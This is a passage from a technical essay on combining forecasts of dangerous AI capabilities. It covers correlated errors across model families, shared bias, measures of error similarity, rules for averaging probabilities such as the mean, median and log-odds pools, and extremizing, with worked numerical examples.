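Suppose again that three forecasts have a spread of 42, in squared months. If their errors are independent, s² is about 63 and the pool's typical error is 4.6 months. If r is 0.8, the same spread implies an s² of 315 and a typical error of 16.5 months. Both figures are rough because three forecasts are too few to estimate a spread precisely. Still, an analyst who took the narrow range as a sign of accuracy could underestimate the pool's typical error by a factor of more than three.

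### Several families

A real pool seldom has one correlation throughout, because errors are usually more alike within a family than between families. Let a be the error correlation within a family and b the lower correlation between families. Each error now has three parts: one that everyone shares, with variance bs²; one that only the family shares, with variance (a − b)s²; and a private part, with variance (1 − a)s². Averaging G families of m members each leaves the first part intact, divides the second by G and divides the third by Gm. The variance of the pool's error is

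s²(b + (a − b)/G + (1 − a)/(Gm)).

The table applies this formula to six forecasters with a = 0.9 and b = 0.6.

| Composition | Error variance of the pool | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| One family of six | 0.92s² | 1.09 |
| Two families of three | 0.77s² | 1.30 |
| Three families of two | 0.72s² | 1.40 |
| Six families of one | 0.67s² | 1.50 |

Averaging two forecasters from different families reduces the variance to 0.80s², whereas averaging any number from one family cannot reduce it below 0.90s². For this reason, asking one language model the same question a hundred times and averaging the results removes little except the random variation between its answers.

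Extra members of one family can even make a plain average worse. Start with one forecaster from each of two families, for a variance of 0.80s², and add four more from the first family. That family now has five sixths of the weight, and the variance rises to 0.83s². (Different weights could prevent this.)

*Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* compared averaging estimates from several people with averaging estimates that one person made by several methods. Both improved accuracy, with diminishing returns, but adding people generally helped much more than adding methods. Each person corresponds to a model family, and the person's methods correspond to the family's members.

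Once every forecaster comes from a different family, only a lower b can reduce the variance much further. With b = 0.6, even an unlimited number of families is equivalent to only 1.67 independent forecasters. If six families were different enough to bring b down to 0.3, the average of one forecast from each would have a variance of 0.42s², equivalent to 2.4 independent forecasters. A pool that combines language models, trend models and people might achieve this if they do not all draw on the same few measurements.

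### When one forecaster is better than another

So far all the forecasters have been equally good. Now suppose that the better of two unbiased forecasters has an error variance of 1, and the other's typical error is k times as large, so that its variance is k². The variance of their average is (1 + k² + 2rk)/4. The average beats the better forecaster if this is less than 1, which means that k² + 2rk − 3 must be negative. Solving for k gives the condition

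k < −r + √(r² + 3).

| Error correlation | Largest k at which averaging still helps |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.73 |
| 0.3 | 1.46 |
| 0.6 | 1.23 |
| 0.8 | 1.11 |

Adding a much less accurate forecaster to an average can still reduce its error if the two forecasters' errors are independent, but if the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second forecaster must be nearly as accurate as the first. For example, one trend model might typically miss by 10 months and another by 12. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average typically misses by 8.9 months, which is better than either model. At a correlation of 0.8, the average misses by 10.4 months, so it would be better to use the first model alone.

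But the analyst has to know which model is better. Picking one of these two at random would give a typical error of 11 months, and at a correlation of 0.8 the analyst would need to pick correctly about 80% of the time to match the average. Few questions about dangerous capabilities have been settled, so analysts often can't be that confident. This is part of the case for a plain average, because its squared error is never larger than the mean of the members' squared errors, whichever member is best.

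The balance between accuracy and correlation depends on the size of the pool. *Optimal Forecasting Groups*, by Lamberson and Page (2012), divides forecasters into types. Members of a type are equally accurate, and their errors have a higher covariance with each other than with those of another type. (The covariance of two forecasters' errors is the correlation between them multiplied by the typical size of each forecaster's error.) The most accurate type should be in the majority in a small pool, but the type with the lowest covariance among its own members should dominate in a large one.

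Suppose a pool can combine repeated runs of one strong language model with forecasts from human specialists. Each run has an error variance of 1, and the covariance between runs is 0.9. Specialists are individually worse, with a variance of 1.6, but the covariance between them is only 0.65. The covariance between a run and a specialist is 0.5. In a pool of three, two runs and one specialist give the average its lowest variance, 0.82. One run and two specialists give 0.83, three runs 0.93 and three specialists 0.97. In a very large pool, however, the best mixture is 27% runs and 73% specialists, with a variance of 0.61. Specialists get the larger share because most of their error is specific to each person and averages out in a large pool, while most of the model's error is the same in every run.

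### Shared bias

All the variance formulas assume that each forecaster's errors average zero over many questions. Yaniv and colleagues (2012) describe an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias, which is a consistent tendency to guess too high or too low. If every forecaster in a pool has the same bias, β, the pool has it too, and its expected squared error is

β² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n).

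Adding forecasters reduces only the second term. Suppose every forecaster's predictions of when AI systems will reach a threshold are 12 months too late on average, and their remaining errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 6 months. One forecaster has a typical error of √(144 + 36) = 13.4 months. Averaging ten forecasters reduces this to 12.1 months, and averaging a million reduces it to 12. If the remaining errors follow a bell curve, two such forecasts fall on opposite sides of the true date only 4% of the time, compared with 50% if they had no bias.

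Biases that differ between forecasters are less harmful than shared ones, because the pool's bias is the average of its members' biases. If one forecaster is typically 12 months late and another is typically 8 months early, their average is typically 2 months late. A biased forecaster can therefore be worth including. *The Composition of Optimally Wise Crowds*, which allows for biased members, finds that accuracy trades off linearly against diversity in large groups.

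A shared bias and an ordinary correlated error are indistinguishable on a single question, because both push all the forecasts in the same direction. Over many questions, correlated errors make the pooled forecast too early on some and too late on others, whereas a shared bias toward late dates makes it repeatedly too late. With enough past results, an analyst can estimate the bias and subtract it, but cannot do the same for a correlated error whose direction changes unpredictably.

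How many results are enough to estimate a bias depends on how independent they are. In the quarters after the 2020 recession, the professional forecasters' average inflation forecast was too low every time, by a growing and then a shrinking amount. A correction could have reduced this bias within that episode, but over the survey's 55 years it was one shared error among many. Most forecasts of dangerous AI capabilities that can be checked so far come from a single short episode of rapid progress, so a string of forecasts that were all too late could be either a bias worth correcting or one shared error.

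## Measuring how far model families err together

To use these formulas, an analyst needs a value for the error correlation. The direct way to get one is to put the same questions to several models and compare their errors once the outcomes are known. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* did this with its 568 yes-or-no questions, which came from the forecasting site Metaculus. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro saw only each question and its background. The correlation was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, about 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini, which gives the mean of 0.77 mentioned earlier. At that level, three models have an effective number of 1.18. (The paper's own figure of 1.3 is the limit for an unlimited number of models.)

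These questions resolved between 2019 and 2025, so the models may have seen some of the answers in training. The paper flagged 154 questions on which all three models were nearly certain and right. Without those questions, the mean correlation was 0.78. This filter is crude because it also removes questions that were simply easy. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) shows how much leaked answers can distort a comparison. Among 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the large commercial models appeared 35.8% more accurate than the small ones. On questions that resolved after every model's training data ended, the gap was 8.9%.

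Newer measurements use different scales. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) tested four Claude models and two Qwen models on events from the prediction market Polymarket. The average correlation was 0.42 for events before the models' training cutoffs and 0.62 for events after them. Among the Claude models, it rose from 0.53 to 0.75. These are correlations between squared errors, so they show whether models do badly on the same questions but not whether they err in the same direction. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) scored each answer as right or wrong and found a correlation of 0.68 between separate runs of the same model. Because the scales differ, these figures cannot be compared. If they could, GPT-4o's errors would be more correlated with Claude's than a model's errors are with its own from another run. The figures therefore do not show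 whether newer models err more or less alike than GPT-4o and its contemporaries did.

### How chance inflates the correlation

Even when errors are measured on a single scale, their correlation can be misleading. In the earlier example of forecasts of 25% and 35%, chance alone made the errors correlate perfectly. If every event in a set has a true probability of 30%, and two forecasters estimate it with independent noise of 10 percentage points, their errors will still correlate almost perfectly.

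The outcome contributes 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to the variance of each forecaster's error, and the noise contributes 0.1² = 0.01. The forecasters share only the outcome's contribution, so their errors have a correlation of 0.21/0.22 = 0.95.

Averaging lowers the Brier score only from 0.22 to 0.215, as expected from this correlation, but it halves the variance of the forecasters' mistakes, from 0.01 to 0.005.

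Less accurate forecasters look more independent on this measure. With noise of 20 points instead of 10, the correlation falls to 0.21/0.25 = 0.84, although the mistakes are unrelated in both cases. *TimeSeek* (2026) may contain a real example. It found correlations from 0.19 to 0.41 between the absolute errors of language models and those of prediction markets. The model with the lowest correlation, Intellect-3, also did poorly on questions the market priced as toss-ups.

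The comparison with people has the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* takes its human range of 0.1 to 0.3 from a 2014 paper by Mannes and colleagues, not from the people who answered the same 568 questions. If forecasters' mistakes are unrelated, a correlation of 0.2 on yes-or-no questions means chance caused only a fifth of their error variance. People who fit that description must have answered more predictable questions than the models did, or made larger individual mistakes. Either would lower the correlation without making their mistakes more independent.

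The same problem affects forecasts of dates. AISI's hacking trend and the converted Lyptus trend put the eight-hour threshold in August and October 2027, respectively 16 and 18 months after Claude Mythos Preview crossed it. Both errors partly reflect the early arrival of one unusually strong model, so they provide little evidence about whether the two trends share a flaw.

### Better measures

Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the models chose the same wrong answer. This measure works well on multiple-choice tests, which have one fixed right answer and several wrong ones. It is useless for yes-or-no forecasts, because two forecasters who are both wrong must have given the same answer. An analyst could apply it to a question with more options, such as the year in which a model will first pass a test. But wrong answers would tend to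 cluster near the right year, so even unrelated forecasters would probably agree some of the time.

Another approach is to correct for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of questions even if they have nothing in common. A measure called error consistency subtracts this expected agreement from the observed agreement and divides by the most that could remain:

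error consistency = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected).

If the two models in fact agree in this sense on 91% of questions, their error consistency is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) extends this measure to one called CAPA. CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement, and it uses the probabilities that the models give to each option instead of only their top choices. A CAPA of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent models of the same accuracy would.

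CAPA was designed for tests with known answers, and correcting for accuracy does not remove the effect of chance on a forecast's measured error. The third approach removes it by replacing the outcome with a reference forecast from a more accurate source and correlating the forecasters' differences from that reference. If the reference is 30% and two models forecast 40% and 45%, their differences are +10 and +15 points whether or not the event happens. *Enhancing the Wisdom of the Crowd With Cognitive-Process Diversity* used this method with people, correlating pairs of judges' departures from the probabilities implied by betting odds on 48 matches.

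The table shows each measure's value for the example above, in which every event has a 30% chance and each forecaster has 10 points of noise. A good measure should be near 0 when the mistakes are unrelated and near 1 when they are identical.

| Measure | Unrelated mistakes | Identical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of errors | 0.95 | 1 |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 1 | 1 |
| Error consistency, counting forecasts above 50% as "yes" | 0.90 | 1 |
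| CAPA, using the probabilities | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Correlation of distances from a perfect reference | 0 | 1 |
| The same, if the reference has 5 points of noise | 0.20 | 1 |

Only the reference forecast clearly separates the two cases, and it does so less well as its errors grow. If its errors were as large as the forecasters', two forecasters' distances from it would have a correlation of 0.5 even if their mistakes were unrelated, because the reference's errors would be part of both distances.

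The published figures from *The Oracle's Fingerprint* allow a rough correction of this kind. The Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions, about half the models' scores of 0.161 to 0.183. If the community's forecasts were the true probabilities, chance would account for 0.084 of every model's error variance. After allowing for each model's average bias, the error variances of GPT-4o and Claude are 0.169 and 0.156, and their covariance is 0.133. Subtracting 0.084 from all three leaves 0.085, 0.072 and 0.049, so the correlation between the two models' mistakes is

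0.049 / √(0.085 × 0.072) = 0.63.

The same calculation gives 0.49 for GPT-4o and Gemini and 0.45 for Claude and Gemini. The average is just over 0.5, compared with 0.77 before the correction. Assuming the models had not seen the outcomes, chance must account for less than 0.084, because the community's forecasts were not perfect, and the true figure probably lies between the two averages. The models' mistakes are therefore substantially correlated, though perhaps much less than the uncorrected average implies.

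A stronger reference is getting harder to find, now that the best AI systems forecast about as well as superforecasters. One solution is to use a forecast made much later, shortly before the question resolves, which can draw on evidence the models didn't have. The models also must not see the reference. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* quotes the managers of the ForecastBench forecasting test as saying that several models copied market forecasts included in their prompts. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market's and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions.

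### Accuracy, developers and architecture

Kim and colleagues used three datasets. Two came from public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests. On the leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, and on Stanford's Helm, 71 models answered 14,042. For the third dataset, 20 models rated how well CVs matched job descriptions, and the researchers compared these ratings with their own. On Helm, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. On Hugging Face, the figures were 42% and 13%.

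The researchers then estimated how much each shared feature added to this agreement, with the others held constant. On Hugging Face, a shared developer added 6.6 percentage points and a shared architecture added 7.6. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement was 5 points higher on Hugging Face and 13.5 points higher on Helm, where a shared developer added only 2.2. Choosing models from different companies may therefore do little to make the strongest models' errors independent.

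Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and calculated each model's average similarity to the others in its group, leaving out pairs from the same developer. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Mistakes were only slightly more similar on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend.

Some of the agreement may come from faults in the tests. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, one of the two tests that Goel and colleagues used. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models gave the same answer, which was marked wrong. In six of those cases, either the official answer was wrong or more than one option was right. The best models miss few questions, so faulty questions may make up a larger share of their apparent errors. A forecasting question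 resolved incorrectly would likewise make every good forecaster look wrong at once.

Both studies tested knowledge and reasoning, not forecasting. The closest evidence on forecasting comes from *Crowdsourced versus large language models forecasting* (Jeddi, Segovia-Martin and Servan-Schreiber, 2026). According to *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), that study found that the more accurate a language model's forecasts were, the more they correlated with the combined forecasts of human crowds.

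That would happen even if models and people shared no mistakes. Suppose the true probabilities in a set of questions have a standard deviation of 30 points, and a crowd estimates them with 10 points of noise. If a model's forecasts had 30 points of independent noise, their correlation with the crowd's would be 0.67. If the model's noise fell to 10 points, the correlation would rise to 0.90, because both sets of forecasts would be close to the truth. Jeddi and colleagues' finding is therefore not a reason to leave an accurate model out of a pool that includes people. To find out whether models and people share mistakes, an analyst would have to compare both with a third, stronger source.

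### Why models make the same mistakes

Leading models are trained on much of the same public text, so they may pick up the same misconceptions from it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found some evidence of this. On questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release, the models' average errors across five topics had a correlation of 0.87 with those of human forecasters. On technology questions, the models and the humans both overestimated the chance of "yes" by about 25 percentage points. Five topics are too few to rule out coincidence, but if shared text is the explanation, a language model and an expert panel can make the same mistake even when neither forecast drew on the other.

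Later training may add to the similarity. Developers commonly train their models to give answers people prefer, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests that this could give different models similar habits when they state probabilities. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* also blames such training in its title. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose, especially among models trained to follow instructions. They also found that using a different architecture, Mamba, might not be enough to make models more diverse.

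Models that search the web can also be misled by the same sources. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) asked three models to use retrieved evidence to decide how prediction-market questions had turned out. Each was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time, but the actual vote was less accurate. The models often failed on the same questions, typically because the evidence was ambiguous, incomplete or misleading.

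Models can also err together because they share a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. When they know little about a new event, they may all fall back on it. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* suggests that this is why correlations rose for events after the training cutoffs. Chance in the outcomes could also explain the rise. Models that remember how an event turned out make almost no error on it, but when they have to forecast, the same unpredictable outcome contributes to all their errors. Relying on a base rate isn't necessarily a mistake, but it becomes one when conditions have changed, for example if models estimate the chance of a new hacking capability from how rarely such capabilities appeared in 2023.

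An analyst outside the developers can't change what a model learned in training, but can change what it reads before forecasting. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that giving each model different evidence helped prevent herding. It recommends that evaluations state how much the evidence overlapped as well as how diverse the models were. A simple test is to run two models with each of two sets of sources. If forecasts from different models with the same sources are more alike than forecasts from the same model with different sources, the sources matter more than the choice of model.

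### Too few settled questions

The correlation that matters here is the one on questions about dangerous capabilities, but few of those questions have been settled. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, only 24 of the 259 questions in the comparison by topic were about technology of any kind. The table uses a standard approximation to show how uncertain a measured correlation of 0.77 would be with different numbers of questions. The last column gives the effective number of forecasters in a pool of three.

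| Settled questions | 95% interval for the correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 568 | 0.73 to 0.80 | 1.15 to 1.22 |
| 24 | 0.53 to 0.90 | 1.08 to 1.45 |
| 10 | 0.27 to 0.94 | 1.04 to 1.94 |

With ten questions, an analyst could not tell whether three forecasters were equivalent to almost two independent ones or barely more than one. The real uncertainty is larger, because the approximation treats the questions as independent even though one model release can settle several. Mythos Preview, for example, settled both the eight-hour threshold and the forecast that a model would reach 90% on Cybench. If four releases settle ten questions each, and a forecaster's errors on questions settled by the same release have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for the effective number, the 40 questions contain about as much information as seven independent ones.

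Most of these measurements compare language models with one another, and a few compare them with markets or human crowds. None includes a trend model or a panel of specialists in AI risk. An analyst who wants to pool language models with both must therefore borrow a correlation from general forecasting questions and test how much the result depends on it. For three language models from different developers, correlations of 0.5 and 0.8 are reasonable values to try, and they give effective numbers of 1.5 and 1.15 independent forecasters.

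## Choosing a rule for averaging probabilities

Probabilities can be pooled by averaging them directly or by averaging their log-odds and converting the result back to a probability. The choice barely matters for moderate forecasts. The two hacking trends gave 70% and 62%, and both methods pool these to 66%. The choice matters much more for small probabilities. For an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group gave 20% and the sceptical group 0.12%, which pool to 10.1% with a plain average and 1.7% with log-odds.

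### Four rules applied to three forecasts

Suppose three forecasters put the chance that an AI system will gain a dangerous capability within a year at 0.5%, 2% and 20%. The mean, or linear pool, is 7.5%, and the median is 2%.

The log-odds pool uses odds, p/(1 − p), instead of probabilities. Here the odds are 0.00503, 0.0204 and 0.25. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.0295, which converts to a probability of 0.0295/1.0295 = 2.9%.

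The harmonic mean averages the reciprocals of the probabilities and then takes the reciprocal of the result: 3/(200 + 50 + 5) = 1.2%.

The table shows how each rule responds if the lowest forecaster becomes far more confident, or if the highest one does.

| Rule | 0.5%, 2%, 20% | 0.001%, 2%, 20% | 0.5%, 2%, 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.5% | 7.3% | 20.8% |
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | 0.37% | 5.1% |
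| Harmonic mean | 1.2% | 0.003% | 1.2% |

When the forecasts are small, the highest one largely determines the mean. The 20% forecast contributes 6.7 of the 7.5 points, so the mean would hardly change if the other two forecasts were zero. The log-odds pool is much more sensitive to the lowest forecast. In a pool of n forecasters, dividing one forecaster's odds by some factor divides the pooled odds by the nth root of that factor, so a single low forecast can pull the pool arbitrarily close to 0%, and a forecast of exactly 0% makes the pool 0%.

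Language models sometimes output 0%, so an analyst who uses this rule has to set a floor, and the choice of floor affects the result. If the lowest of the three forecasts is 0%, a floor of 0.1% gives a pooled forecast of 1.7%, and a floor of 0.001% gives 0.37%.

Each rule suits a different account of why the forecasters disagree. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) describes a common account, in which every forecaster perceives the same true probability with some random error. The mean is the better rule if these errors average zero on the probability scale, and the log-odds pool is better if they average zero on the log-odds scale. The log-odds assumption is more plausible for rare events, because a forecaster can overestimate a 2% chance by ten percentage points but cannot underestimate it by more than two.

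The mean also has a justification that doesn't assume random error. If exactly one forecaster has the right model, and each is equally likely to be that one, the probability of the event is the mean of their forecasts.

The median works well as long as forecasts are equally likely to fall above or below the right answer. It ignores how far off they are, so careless outliers have little effect on it, but the information in a well-informed outlier is also lost. In a small pool, the median can depend heavily on which forecasts are included.

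The harmonic mean is appropriate for averaging waiting times. If the forecasts of 0.5%, 2% and 20% are constant yearly risks, the expected waits are 200, 50 and 5 years. Their average is 85 years, which is the expected wait for a constant yearly risk of about 1.2%, the harmonic mean of the three forecasts. But 1.2% is a poor estimate of the risk in the coming year, which is 7.5%, the arithmetic mean, if each forecaster is equally likely to be right.

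### The dispute over the geometric mean of odds

In 2021 the researcher Jaime Sevilla argued that forecasters should use the geometric mean of odds by default, partly because the arithmetic mean of probabilities wastes information from confident forecasters. Suppose an outsider gives an event a 10% chance and an insider gives it 1 in 1,000. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, and it barely changes if the insider says 1 in 10,000 instead. The geometric mean of odds gives a probability of 1.04% in the first case and 0.33% in the second.

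Another argument favored log-odds pools because they give the same answer whether the analyst pools before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose all three forecasters in the example above agree that a test result is ten times as likely if the capability is coming as if it isn't. Each forecaster's odds rise tenfold, so the forecasts become 5%, 17% and 71%, with a mean of 31%. But if the analyst updates the original mean of 7.5% instead, the answer is 45%. The log-odds pool gives 23% in either order. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity, and among the standard rules only log-odds pools have it.

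This objection to the mean is weaker than it looks. The test result is also evidence about the forecasters, since it favours the one that gave it the highest probability. An analyst who shifts the appropriate amount of weight to that forecaster gets 45% in both orders.

The mean is also consistent in a way that the log-odds pool is not, because its results for separate years add up to its result for the whole period. Suppose one forecaster gives a capability a 1% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 9% chance in 2028, and another gives 9% and 1%. Both give it a 10% chance of arriving in one of those two years. The means for the separate years are 5% each, which add up to 10%. The log-odds pools are 3.1% each, which add up to about 6%, although pooling the two-year forecasts directly gives 10%.

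Sevilla's remaining argument for pooling log-odds was that it is more accurate. He cited *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which tested a log-odds pool with one adjustable parameter on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. The pool beat several widely used alternatives. Sevilla's own *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (2021) reports results for 899 settled questions from Metaculus. The Brier score was 0.130 for the log-odds pool, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean. Giving recent forecasts more weight improved the mean's score to 0.122, so weighting mattered more than the choice of rule.

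These results favour the log-odds pool on ordinary questions. They are much weaker evidence about catastrophes, because 36% of the Metaculus events happened, and such questions provide little information about how a rule performs when probabilities are around 1%.

Critics replied that the log-odds pool gives too much weight to extremely confident forecasters. Suppose one surveyor puts the chance that a building will collapse tonight at 50% and another puts it at one in ten trillion. The log-odds pool gives a chance of about one in three million, yet nobody should sleep in that building. A defender of the rule could answer that a calibrated surveyor would never say one in ten trillion without decisive evidence. This assumes the surveyor is calibrated at such extremes, and forecasters of AI catastrophe have no track record that could show that they are.

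The philosopher Toby Ord objected more generally that no rule can be right if it takes only the forecasts as input. Suppose three players, A, B and C, are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. A and B each look at their own card and estimate the chance that C will win. If both say 50%, every kind of average gives 50%, but the right answer is 100%, because neither A nor B has the king and so C must have it.

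Sevilla later added exceptions to his recommendation. The main one was to use the mean when forecasts come from models with mutually exclusive assumptions. He also suggested the median when a pool contains badly calibrated outliers that the analyst cannot remove.

The exception for exclusive assumptions covers many trend models. Suppose a trend model gives a capability a 20% chance by some deadline if recent progress continues, and a 0.5% chance if progress returns to its older, slower pace. If the two scenarios are equally likely, the trend forecast is the mean of the two probabilities, 10.25%, as with the earlier scenarios for AI progress. An expert panel that has considered both scenarios, along with everything else it knows, gives 2%. Pooling 10.25% and 2% in log-odds gives 4.6%. Using log-odds at both steps would give 2.6%, because it would treat the two scenarios as two opinions about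 the same future.

Real forecasts don't always fit one category. The concerned and sceptical groups had each heard the other's arguments, which favours the log-odds pool, but they may also hold incompatible views of how AI will develop, which favours the mean. An analyst who cannot decide should publish both 1.7% and 10.1%. (Which figure to act on when the harm would be severe is a separate question, considered later.)

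### Shared and independent evidence

All four rules give an answer between the lowest and highest forecasts, but when forecasters have different evidence, the right answer can lie well outside that range.

Suppose three forecasters all start from a 1% chance that a capability will arrive this year. Each then examines some evidence and reaches 5%. If all three read the same report, that report should count once, and the combined forecast is 5%.

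If their evidence is independent, it should count three times. The starting odds are 1/99 and each forecaster's final odds are 5/95, so each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by

(5/95) / (1/99) = 5.21.

Applying all three pieces to the starting odds gives

(1/99) × 5.21³ = 1.43,

which is a probability of 1.43/2.43 = 59%.

"Independent" here means that once the outcome is known, one forecaster's evidence does not help predict another's. Two forecasters who read different news stories based on the same leaked document do not meet this condition.

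The forecasts alone don't show which case applies. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar illustrate this with a basket that contains one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Somebody draws a coin at random, and two forecasters each see it land heads once, so both put the chance that it is two-headed at 2/3. If they saw the same flip, the pooled probability should be 2/3. If they saw different flips, it should be 4/5.

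Most evidence about AI is somewhere between these extremes. A simple model covers the whole range. Represent each forecaster's evidence by a number that follows a bell curve, with a higher average if the event is going to happen than if it isn't. All the curves have the same width, and once the outcome is fixed, any two forecasters' numbers have a correlation of ρ. The pooled log-odds are then

base log-odds + (average shift from the base) × n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

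The multiplier has the same form as the effective number, with ρ in place of the error correlation. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) derives matching weights for equally informed experts in a closely related model. The table applies the formula to the three forecasters who moved from 1% to 5%.

| Correlation of evidence | Multiplier | Pooled probability |
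|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 59% |
| 0.3 | 1.88 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 6.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 5% |

Even modest overlap removes most of the effect. For language models from different developers, the error correlations of 0.5 to 0.8 suggested earlier are only a rough substitute for ρ, because they measure overlap in mistakes rather than in evidence. If ρ is close to that range, three such models that all forecast 5% justify a pooled forecast of about 6% to 11%, not 59%.

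### Extremizing

Extremizing is the usual way to allow for independent evidence. In its standard form it moves a pooled probability away from 50% with the formula

pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which multiplies the log-odds by a. With a = 2, a pooled forecast of 80% becomes 94% and one of 20% becomes 6%.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) explains why moving an averaged forecast further from 50% often helps. One reason is that random errors pull the mean towards 50%. If the best forecast is 99%, a forecaster can be at most one point too high but many points too low. This pull does not affect the median, and probably does not affect the log-odds pool either. The other reason is that forecasters moderate their answers because they know they lack some of the evidence. Each can be right to do so, but a group with more evidence between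 its members should be more confident than any of them. This second reason applies whichever average the analyst uses.

They tested this on a forecasting tournament about international events, with nearly 2,000 participants. On the 80 questions with two possible answers, they looked for the value of a that would have given the best Brier score. For the mean forecast of self-described experts, it was 2.43, which improved the score from 0.187 to 0.148. For non-experts, it was 3.08, which improved the score from 0.196 to 0.139. The best values for the median forecasts were lower, at 1.78 for experts and 2.34 for non-experts. These differences fit both explanations, since the median avoids the effect of noise and experts presumably have more of the evidence. But the researchers chose and scored each value on the same questions, so the gains would probably be smaller on new ones. In later work,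 they also found groups whose forecasts were already too extreme and needed a value below 1.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any linear pool (weighted average) of two or more distinct, calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated.

For example, suppose an event of some kind happens half the time, and two forecasters each receive a signal that is right 80% of the time. Each says 80% after a positive signal and 20% after a negative one, so both are perfectly calibrated. When both say 80%, their average is 80%. But if their signals are independent, both will be positive 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time when the event is going to happen and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time when it isn't. The true probability is therefore 0.64/0.68 ≈ 94%. Averaging their log-odds also gives 80%, so switching to that rule doesn't fix the error.

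Suppose that half the time both forecasters receive the same signal. When they both forecast 80%, the true probability is only 86%, so a pooled forecast of 80% is fairly close. If they always receive the same signal, 80% is exactly right.

Overconfidence can also offset the problem. If the two forecasters had independent signals but exaggerated them, each saying 90% instead of 80%, their average would be 90%, much closer to the true 94%. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, notes that linear pooling can improve calibration when forecasters are overconfident.

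Shared evidence can even require the analyst to make the average less extreme. Lichtendahl and colleagues give an example in which two experts initially consider every loan default rate equally likely. Each expert sees the outcomes of two past loans, one of which they both see, and estimates the chance that the next loan will default. The first saw two defaults and says 75%. The second saw one and says 50%. Between them, they saw three different loans, two of which defaulted, so the correct estimate is 60%. Their average of 62.5% is too high because it counts the shared default twice.

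#### Rare events

For rare events, the standard formula can move the forecast in the wrong direction. With a = 1.5, it lowers the log-odds pool in the first example from 2.9% to 0.5%, because 2.9% is below 50%. That makes sense only if the forecasters started from 50% and found evidence against the event. If they started from 1%, then 2.9% reflects evidence for the event, and independent evidence should raise the pool.

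Lichtendahl and colleagues therefore define extremizing as moving a forecast away from the base rate. In Phoenix, where it rains on about 10% of days, a 40% forecast of rain is more extreme than a 30% forecast, even though 40% is closer to 50%. Using data on mortgage defaults (base rate 8.5%) and defective used cars (12.3%), they found that rules that include a base rate were more accurate than existing methods.

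The table applies a factor of 1.5 to the same pooled forecast from different starting points.

| Starting point | Pooled forecast | After extremizing by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 4.8% |

The highest result is nearly ten times the lowest, although the forecasts and the factor are the same. If a catastrophe has never happened, forecasters can't use its past frequency to determine which starting point is right.

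Sevilla's *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* shows that a good base rate can improve extremizing but is hard to get. He had been sceptical of extremizing because analysts could choose whatever factor fitted past results. He changed his mind after a theoretical paper by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden supplied a factor that depends only on the number of forecasters and approaches 1.73 in large pools. On the Metaculus questions, with recent forecasts weighted more heavily, extremizing away from 50% by this factor improved the log-odds pool's Brier score from 0.116 to 0.111. Extremizing away from 36% improved it to 0.106, but 36% was the share of those same questions that resolved "yes", which nobody could have known in advance.

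The factor of 1.73 comes from a worst-case analysis in which an adversary chooses what each forecaster knows, within certain limits. Sevilla reports that Neyman argued the factor should ultimately come from data. In a comment on Sevilla's article, Neyman wrote that analysts should probably extremize less when forecasts are close together, because this suggests that the forecasters share information.

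One reader suggested using an earlier pooled forecast on the same question as the base rate. This could work for an expert panel that answers the same question in several rounds, since the earlier round shows roughly where its members started. It would not work for a new question, or if the members had based their latest answers on one another's.

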